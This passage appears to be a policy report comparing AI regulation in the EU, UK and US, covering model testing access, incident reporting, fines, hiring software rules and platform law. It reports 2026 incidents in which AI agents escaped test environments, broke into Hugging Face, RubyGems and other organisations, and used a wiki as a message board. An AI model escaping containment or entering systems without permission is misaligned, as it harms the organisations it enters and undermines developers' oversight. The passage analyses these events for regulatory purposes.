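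The American record is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Since June 2026, every company that deals with CAISI has known that the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, can stop the company's foreign sales by letter. Some of the cooperation since then may be due more to that knowledge than to goodwill.

Critics of voluntary access worry that a company with a lot to hide can avoid testing. Suppose a developer discovers, a week before a launch, that its new model gives novices useful help with a pathogen. An outside test would probably delay the launch while a rival goes ahead. Under AISI's and CAISI's arrangements, the developer may skip the test or offer a short one on the customer version. An institute that depends on invitations from developers also has a reason not to embarrass them, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if this had softened its reports.

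Europe's experience with Mythos gives the critics some support. The EU had sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share the model, less than two months before the AI Office's powers took effect. The EU confirmed only in September that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). A spokesman credited "constructive engagement" and mentioned no legal order. The approaching deadline may have helped, but the export directive also blocked foreign access for part of June, so the timing is weak evidence that it did. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models.

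AISI's loss of access in September doesn't fit either side's argument well. The reported cause was a request from Washington, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a fault in Mythos 5.1. A British law could have penalised companies that sell in Britain for refusing access, but it could not have made the US government allow the transfer. Washington had shown in June that it could forbid one outright. The AI Office could face the same problem if it ever orders access to a model that American officials want to keep in the US.

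A legal power seems worth having in reserve, with voluntary testing as the normal practice, because none of the other arrangements puts pressure on a company that would rather not be tested. In Britain, a developer that fears the result can decline, and AISI has no right to ask why. A legal power also needs skilled testers, and on the published figures AISI has roughly three times as many as the AI Office's evaluation unit.

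## Incident reports, fines and the power to stop a model

Testing will always miss some faults, so the EU and three American states also require developers to tell officials when something goes seriously wrong, though Britain does not. The rules were first seriously tested in the summer of 2026, when models that several companies were evaluating entered the computer systems of outside organisations.

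### How fast developers must report

Under the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives its signatories firmer deadlines, which depend on the kind of harm. New York sets a single deadline, while California and Illinois each set a usual deadline and a shorter one for emergencies.

| Where | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
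|---|---|---|
| EU (Code of Practice) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU (Code of Practice) | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU (Code of Practice) | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU (Code of Practice) | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, Illinois | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
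| California, Illinois | Critical safety incident with imminent danger to life | 24 hours |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| UK | Any | No duty |

The EU gives a company ten days to report a death but only two to report a crippled power grid. The grid deadline is probably shorter because other operators can limit the damage if they hear quickly, whereas it may take a while to establish that a model was involved in a death.

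Under the Code, the first report can be short. The company adds what it learns at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days. California requires much less. A report there covers the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). California's 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police.

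The Code's deadlines start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and California's start from the discovery of the incident. A company that monitors its models badly may therefore be allowed to report an incident later, because it takes longer to notice it.

The public will see little of what companies report, because California exempts the reports from its public records law. The state can pass them to legislators, the governor or the federal government, but CalMatters (2025) notes that even they may get versions with trade secrets removed. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) will publish a report on the incidents reported to it. Members of the public, such as a victim or a researcher who finds traces of an escaped agent, can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

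No AI law in Britain requires a developer to report an escaped model. An organisation that loses personal data in an attack generally has to tell the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours, but that duty falls on the victim, which may not know that a model was responsible.

### The incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and informed law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models, which had escaped from a test environment, were responsible.

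The agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The OECD's incident database entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), lists four other platforms among the victims. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

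Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By early September it had disclosed a fourth case. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but had not tried to hide what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

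Two more OpenAI cases came to light in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the EU's response, describes both. OpenAI's agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and in May they had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, published the account of the RubyGems attack.

| Incident | How the public learned of it | What the EU's AI Office received |
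|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | A notification from OpenAI |
| Claude models at outside organisations | Anthropic, from 30 July | Documents that Anthropic handed over voluntarily |
| OpenAI agents on the Graz wiki | OpenAI's confirmation on 5 September | An incident report, which the Commission confirmed on 7 September |
| OpenAI agents at RubyGems | Researchers on 11 September | No formal incident report, as of September |

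### Which reports the law required

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach fell under the AI Act, but that similar incidents in future may not. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology companies, pointed out that one model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI therefore had duties under the Act for that model. If the only model to escape had been unreleased, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not yet apply to it.

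OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, according to reporting linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It knew of its models' role by 21 July. Counted from that day, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have fallen on 26 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 5 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 24 July if its law had been in force.

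It is doubtful that California's duty applied. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developer could apply. Anthropic found that its models concealed nothing, which seems to exclude its four cases. OpenAI's cases are harder to judge, because a model that leaves its test environment has got past a control but has not necessarily deceived anyone.

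If this reading is right, companies could leave some of the best-known escapes of AI agents out of their incident reports to California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The state might still learn of these escapes from the regular summaries of risk from internal use that SB 53 requires, but those summaries assess what could happen and may arrive months later.

The EU's rules reach further but are vague about how serious an incident has to be. In the RubyGems case, for example, a Commission spokesman quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. An intrusion that causes little lasting damage does not fit easily into any category in the Act's definition. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but a company can dispute whether a breach was serious.

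OpenAI's leaders knew about the Graz case for weeks before they confirmed it publicly, according to The Next Web, which Cornelißen cites. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when OpenAI's report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the deadline. He complained that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

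### Responses in Washington and London

No federal statute requires an American developer to report that a model has escaped. The first official body to hear of the Hugging Face breach seems to have been a law enforcement agency, which Hugging Face notified. Criminal law does not fit such a case well, because the main federal anti-hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI did not intend its models to enter Hugging Face's computers.

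The administration is not known to have ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to do anything in response, whereas it issued an export directive against Anthropic in June. The closest thing to a federal remedy was the companies' promise of internal controls in the voluntary White House accord.

Britain contributed mainly through testing. Anthropic's September assessment mentions a separate incident that British government testers reported. But the government could not require the companies to explain themselves, and for part of September AISI had no access to some of the newest American models. If an agent had entered a British organisation's systems, the organisation would have depended on the developer's goodwill to find out what had happened.

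### Brussels since August

Reuters reported in Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the European Commission was already in talks with the two companies on 31 July. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including the power to fine, began two days later. The duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025, but any fine for a report that was already overdue in July would be open to challenge because the Commission did not yet have the power to impose one.

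The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, found them more complicated than the title suggests. Cornelißen puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Some questions dealt with safety and security, and others with copyright and transparency. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties to assess risks and report incidents.

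Most of these went to companies that had no informal contact with the AI Office. They were not at first aimed at the companies behind the summer's incidents, and in September the Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. But Regnier took a harder tone in public, saying on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers this the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

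By October, the Commission had asked both companies about their incidents. According to Constantin, it asked whether they ran models in environments that the models could not break out of. It also asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices. Uuk relays a further question about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question matters beyond these cases because a company can report only the incidents it detects.

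In early December the Commission was still studying the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, according to the Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarises. Four months after its powers began, the AI Office had asked many questions but had announced no fine and no order against a model. That is slow compared with the industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new flagship models in the meantime, though it is not especially slow for an EU investigation.

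### Protection for employees who speak up

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance observed that almost everything the public knew about the Hugging Face incident came from the company responsible for it. Employees are often the only other people who know what happened, so the value of a reporting duty depends partly on whether they can safely contradict their employer.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It forbids employers to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish people who report a breach on reasonable grounds, and it lets them go straight to the authorities. If an employer dismisses such a person, it must prove it had another reason. The AI Office has a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).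 The office has separate channels for complaints about AI systems and for companies that build products on someone else's model. The directive's weak point is that many of the people who test frontier models work in California, where a European ban on dismissal would be hard to enforce.

California's own protections matter more for those people. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it. An engineer who works on something else and discovers the same danger has to rely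 on California's general whistleblower law.

Illinois also has a clause for whistleblowers, but New York's RAISE Act has none. New York's general labour law still protects employees who report a violation of law or a substantial danger to public safety. British employment law similarly protects workers who reveal a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety, and it sets easier conditions for disclosure to an official regulator than to a newspaper. But no British regulator is responsible for frontier models, and a company that hides an escaped agent may not have broken any legal duty.

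### What a violation costs

The maximum EU fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 per cent is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and O'Melveny notes that it applies to large frontier developers. These have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but sets no penalty if they fail to.

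| Yearly turnover (euros or dollars) | EU maximum | Share of turnover | California maximum per violation | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | €15 million | 15% | None | – |
| 1 billion | €30 million | 3% | $1 million | 0.1% |
| 20 billion | €600 million | 3% | $1 million | 0.005% |

Ignoring the exchange rate, the company in the last row would have to commit 600 violations in California for its fines to match the EU's maximum. New York allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the first version of the RAISE Act that the legislature approved. Illinois can penalise outside auditors as well as developers. In all these states, a company that earns billions could treat the fine for a missed report as a minor expense. The embarrassment and loss of customers from a state lawsuit would probably hurt it more.

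The Commission can fine a provider less than the EU maximum, and has to weigh the gravity and duration of the violation when it sets the amount. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. A provider is liable only if it acted intentionally or negligently, but the Commission does not have to prove that a model was dangerous to impose a fine. It can also fine a company for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer, so the companies' replies to the October questions carry a separate legal risk, whatever the courts decide about escapes during tests.

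Britain has no fine specific to frontier models. The Information Commissioner can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but only for breaches of data protection law.

### Who could stop a dangerous model

In the EU, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concern about it. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, both would mean switching off access from Europe. Recalling an open-weight model would achieve little, because nobody can retrieve the copies that people have downloaded.

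The Commission usually begins with a structured dialogue. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding, and the case can end there. This gives a cooperative company a way to keep its model on sale. A company that refused would face a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover. The procedure is thorough but seems ill-suited to an emergency.

American officials have no general power to take a model off the market, though bills in Congress would create one. The Commerce Department's export controls come closest. The June directive led Anthropic to shut off two models completely, and did so faster than the EU's procedure is likely to. But the directive covered only foreigners, and a company that could check its customers' nationality might have kept selling to Americans.

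The three state statutes do not give officials the power to order a model's withdrawal, though a state attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own safety framework. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, a "kill switch" that CSIS calls one of the bill's most controversial provisions. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this requirement.

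No British authority can halt a general-purpose model for being dangerous, but regulators can stop particular uses. For example, the Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data, and the medicines regulator can act against an unsafe medical device. A model that helped people build weapons but handled personal data lawfully would fall outside both powers. Ministers would have to persuade the developer or ask Parliament for an emergency law.

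Even the EU's power would have been little use during the Hugging Face breach. The models were running in an OpenAI test and the attack lasted a weekend, so withdrawing a product from European customers would not have stopped it. Only Hugging Face's security staff, who contained the intrusion, and OpenAI's employees were in a position to intervene.

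## Rules for AI used in hiring, credit, medicine and policing

Only a few companies develop frontier models, but thousands sell or use software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or reads medical scans. The EU differs most from the UK and the US in how it regulates such software. It has one list of sensitive uses and one set of duties for all of them, while the other two mostly rely on existing law, sector regulators and, in the US, the states.

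### A hiring program in the EU

The European Commission counts software that ranks job applicants for interview as high-risk. A program can avoid this label if it does only a minor task, such as converting CVs to a common format. But a program that profiles people is always high-risk, and ranking applicants by their likely performance almost certainly counts as profiling. The Commission's guidelines on these distinctions were still in draft in June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

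From 2 December 2027, the software company will have to take these steps before it sells a new program:

1. Risk management: it works out how the program could harm applicants, for example by marking down people who took time off to raise children. It reduces these risks and keeps checking for them after the sale.
2. Data: it uses relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examines the data for bias. A program that learns from a firm's past hiring decisions can also learn its managers' prejudices.
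3. Documentation and logging: it writes a technical file and makes the program record events automatically, so that investigators can later trace what happened.
4. Human oversight: it designs the program so that a recruiter can understand its limits and overrule it.
5. Accuracy and security: it achieves an appropriate level of both and states the program's accuracy in the instructions.
6. Quality management: it sets up written procedures for all this work.
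7. Conformity assessment: it checks that the program meets the requirements, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the program in an EU database.

The company does the assessment in the last step itself. Among the uses that the Act lists, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. National authorities can still demand the technical file later and fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

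The employer has duties too. It must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the program, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the program.

To test whether a program disadvantages an ethnic group, a company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data if they cannot find and correct bias without it, provided they delete it afterwards. The Digital Omnibus on AI extended this permission to employers and to other kinds of AI.

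### Practices the EU prohibits

The AI Act bans nine practices outright:

- harmful manipulation or deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability
- social scoring
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- recognising emotions in workplaces and schools
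- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or religion
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places
- generating non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, a ban added by the Omnibus

Some of the bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition to look for a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack, normally with permission from a judge or an independent authority.

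The ban on recognising emotions at work matters for hiring because the Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace. If the software company added a feature that judged candidates' emotions from their faces in video interviews, its product, now legal but high-risk, would become illegal, and the maximum fine would rise to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover.

### The same program in Britain

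In Britain, a company does not have to classify, certify or register its AI hiring program. The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as sex, race, age or disability. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. A rejected applicant can take the employer to a tribunal, but first has to suspect that the program was unfair, which is hard for someone who sees only their own rejection.

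Data protection law also imposes some duties that apply before anyone complains. The employer must use applicants' data fairly and assess the risks of processing that is likely to endanger their rights. If the program rejects people without meaningful human involvement, they can contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made such automated decisions easier to justify but kept these safeguards. Much depends on what counts as "meaningful" involvement, since a recruiter who approves 480 rejections in a minute has barely looked at them.

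The Information Commissioner's Office found serious faults in AI recruitment tools without needing an AI statute. It audited companies that supply the tools and reported in November 2024 that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, while others inferred candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names. The office made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. However, the companies had agreed to the audits, and nothing requires a new supplier to undergo one before it starts selling.

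### The same program in the United States

American federal law also starts from rules against discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hiring practices that disproportionately exclude a group, even unintentionally. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies published in 1978, a group's selection rate suggests a problem if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. If the program shortlists 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the women's rate is about 67% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold. The employer then has to show that the program measures something the job requires.

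President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue. They may also be able to sue the company that supplied the screening software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a claim could proceed against one such supplier on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

Some states and cities have added their own rules. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of many hiring tools, and Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring.

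Colorado tried to go much further with its AI Act of 2024, the closest American counterpart to the EU's high-risk rules. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and users to carry out impact assessments. The act never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and then, after a federal lawsuit challenged it, the state's attorney general promised not to enforce it that summer.

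On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It keeps requirements for transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). These are close to the safeguards in British data protection law.

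Colorado's new AI law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. It protects job applicants who live in Colorado, according to Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*, so an employer in another state may have to comply when it screens a Colorado resident.

| A program that ranks applicants | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific rules | AI Act, from December 2027 | None | No federal statute; Colorado from January 2027, and some other states and cities |
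| Checks before sale | Seven steps by the software company | None specific to AI | None under federal law |
| Testing for bias | Required | No general duty | Required yearly in New York City |
| Human review | Program must allow a person to overrule it | On request, if no person was meaningfully involved | Among the safeguards in Colorado's law |

The difference from the EU has little practical effect yet. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant in Paris must rely on anti-discrimination and data protection law, much like one in London.

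### Credit, medicine and policing

Credit rules follow the same pattern as hiring rules. The EU classes credit scoring as high-risk too, and lenders that use scoring software must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority requires lenders to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the main reasons for the refusal, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

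The EU, the UK and the US are closest on medicine, because each already regulated medical devices before AI became common. Software that diagnoses cancer from a scan generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration in the US, and outside assessment in Britain and the EU. In the EU, the AI Act adds requirements on data, logging and oversight to that assessment. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where device law and other product laws already give equal protection, so that companies don't have to meet the same requirement twice.

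The EU, the UK and the US differ widely on policing. Besides its bans, the EU lists several police uses of AI as high-risk, such as software that evaluates the reliability of evidence. British limits have come partly from the courts. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. In the US, Congress has left police use of facial recognition largely to states and cities, whose rules vary.

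### Harmonised standards

The AI Act requires a hiring program to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Technical standards are supposed to turn such phrases into instructions that engineers can follow. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

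That reference creates the legal presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a company following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A company can comply without a standard, but it must then prove that its own methods are good enough, which is hardest for a small firm with no legal department.

EN 18286, which covers quality management, was the only harmonised standard for the AI Act published by October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October. The standard helps a company to organise its work, but following it gives no presumption that a hiring program is accurate or its training data representative. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates in claiming that the standard "changes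 everything".

The other standards are late. In October 2025 the two bodies decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make them available as standards by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The logging standard reached public consultation in May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date listed on iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) page. The German standards body, DIN (2026), was collecting comments on the risk management draft until 11 November. EN 18286 took three months after its adoption to gain legal effect, so the risk management standard is unlikely to gain it before 2027.

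DIN sells that draft for €173.40 or more, which may discourage the public from commenting on it. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

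Accounts of the Omnibus give different adoption dates because it passed through several stages. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The published text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
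| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Simpler quality management | Only the smallest firms | Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies |
| Simpler technical documentation | Small and medium-sized firms | Also "small mid-caps" |
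| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Machinery law, with matching requirements by 2 August 2028 |

Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized firm but have fewer than 750 employees. They get a lower maximum fine for most violations. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum for breaking the high-risk rules falls from €15 million to €3 million. The reduction does not apply to prohibited practices.

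The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

The first eight bans remained in force. The list of high-risk uses did not change, and neither did the main duties on risk management, logging and human oversight. The software company in the example has 16 more months to prepare and perhaps less paperwork, but it will still have to take the same seven steps.

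### Was the delay justified?

According to the regulation's preamble, the EU delayed the rules because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, so keeping the original date would have significantly raised companies' costs. The European Parliament, which approved the text by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, also said the delay was meant to prevent legal uncertainty.

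Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only delayed the underlying problem. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus left those demands in place. This is a fair description of the changes for hiring software, but less so for machinery, where they were substantial.

There is a strong case for some delay, because no harmonised standard had legal effect on 2 August 2026. But the new deadlines are fixed. The Commission had proposed linking them to the readiness of standards and other guidance, with the same dates as the latest possible deadlines. If the standards are late again, companies will face the same uncertainty in December 2027.

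The delay also lets more systems avoid the high-risk rules, which will not apply to a system put on the market before the new date unless its design later changes significantly. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale to private employers indefinitely without going through the seven steps. Regular updates may eventually bring many such programs under the rules, but a company that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to launch early and change little. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

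## Online platforms and AI-generated content

The EU, the UK and the US wrote their main platform laws with human users in mind. These laws set out who is responsible when a post is illegal or harmful, but they are poorly suited to AI because a chatbot's answer is not clearly a post by a user.

### Who is responsible for a user's post

In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids courts to treat a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If someone falsely accuses a neighbour in a post on X, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote it but not X, even if X ignores the neighbour's complaint. Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and sex trafficking, but it blocks most other lawsuits against platforms over users' posts.

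The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 gives platforms a weaker immunity. A platform such as X is not liable for an illegal post until it learns of the post, and it must then act quickly to stay protected. British law has a similar rule.

The DSA also puts extra duties on any service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Every year the company must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take reasonable steps against them. An outside auditor checks its work. The European Commission can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

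Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services of all sizes and is enforced by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the main duties. A platform must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the worst kinds, and remove illegal content swiftly once it knows about it. If children are likely to use the service, it must also assess the risks to them and use highly effective age checks to keep them away from pornography. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw their services, or to have the site blocked in Britain.

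Congress has imposed no comparable duties, but it did pass the narrower Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, enforces this duty. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026).

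| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act | Section 230; Take It Down Act |
| Can a victim sue the platform over a user's post? | Only if it knew and did not act quickly | Only if it knew and did not act quickly | Usually not |
| Risk assessment | Yearly, for services with 45 million EU users | Required of platforms of any size | None |
| Deadline for removing intimate images | No fixed number of hours in the DSA | "Swiftly", once the platform knows | 48 hours after a valid request |
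| Maximum penalty | 6% of turnover | £18 million or 10% of revenue | $53,088 per violation of the 48-hour rule |

### When a chatbot is the author

If a chatbot made up the accusation against the neighbour, its developer probably could not rely on Section 230. The immunity covers only information provided by someone else, and the statute treats anyone who helped create the information, even in part, as a provider of it. The developer could argue that the user asked for the text and that the model only recombined what other people had written. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the immunity, but the court has not decided the question.

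The DSA covers search engines and services that store what their users provide. It therefore covers a chatbot built into the social network X as part of that service. Its coverage of a chatbot on its own website is less clear, unless the chatbot counts as a search engine. OpenAI reported in late 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold for the act's heavier duties. A chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share its answers may not come under the DSA, although the AI Act still applies to it.

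Britain has the same gap. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Even when the act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything it produces. If Grok, the chatbot on X, posts a degrading but not pornographic image of a woman where other users can see it, X has duties concerning that image. If the standalone Grok app sends the same image privately to one person, the app's provider may have none. Ofcom said that only the government and Parliament could change its powers, and that ministers had promised to look at how to regulate chatbots.

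### Labels and rules for companion chatbots

The AI Act has required some labelling since 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. They must also make image, audio, video and text generators mark their output in a form that software can detect, although they had until 2 December to do this for generators already on the market. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, a realistic fake of a real person, place or event, must disclose that it is artificial.

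California has a narrower law, which took effect on the same day in August. Companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must embed hidden marks in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool to detect them. Britain has no general requirement to label AI-generated content.

Labels help against fraud and political fakes, which work only if people believe them. They do little for a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude picture of her, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake.

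Rules specifically for companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, exist mainly in American states. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for the minor. New York requires similar reminders for users of any age.

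The EU has no separate statute on companion chatbots, so it relies on the AI Act's disclosure rule and its ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including their age. In the UK, the duties to protect children apply only to chatbots that the Online Safety Act covers. Children who use companion chatbots may therefore have more specific protection in California than in the EU or the UK.

### What Grok did

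In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). People soon found they could reply to a stranger's photo on X with a request such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", two prompts quoted in LexisNexis' *EU opens probe into Musk’s Grok over sexual AI deepfakes* (2026). Grok would then publish the altered picture on X.

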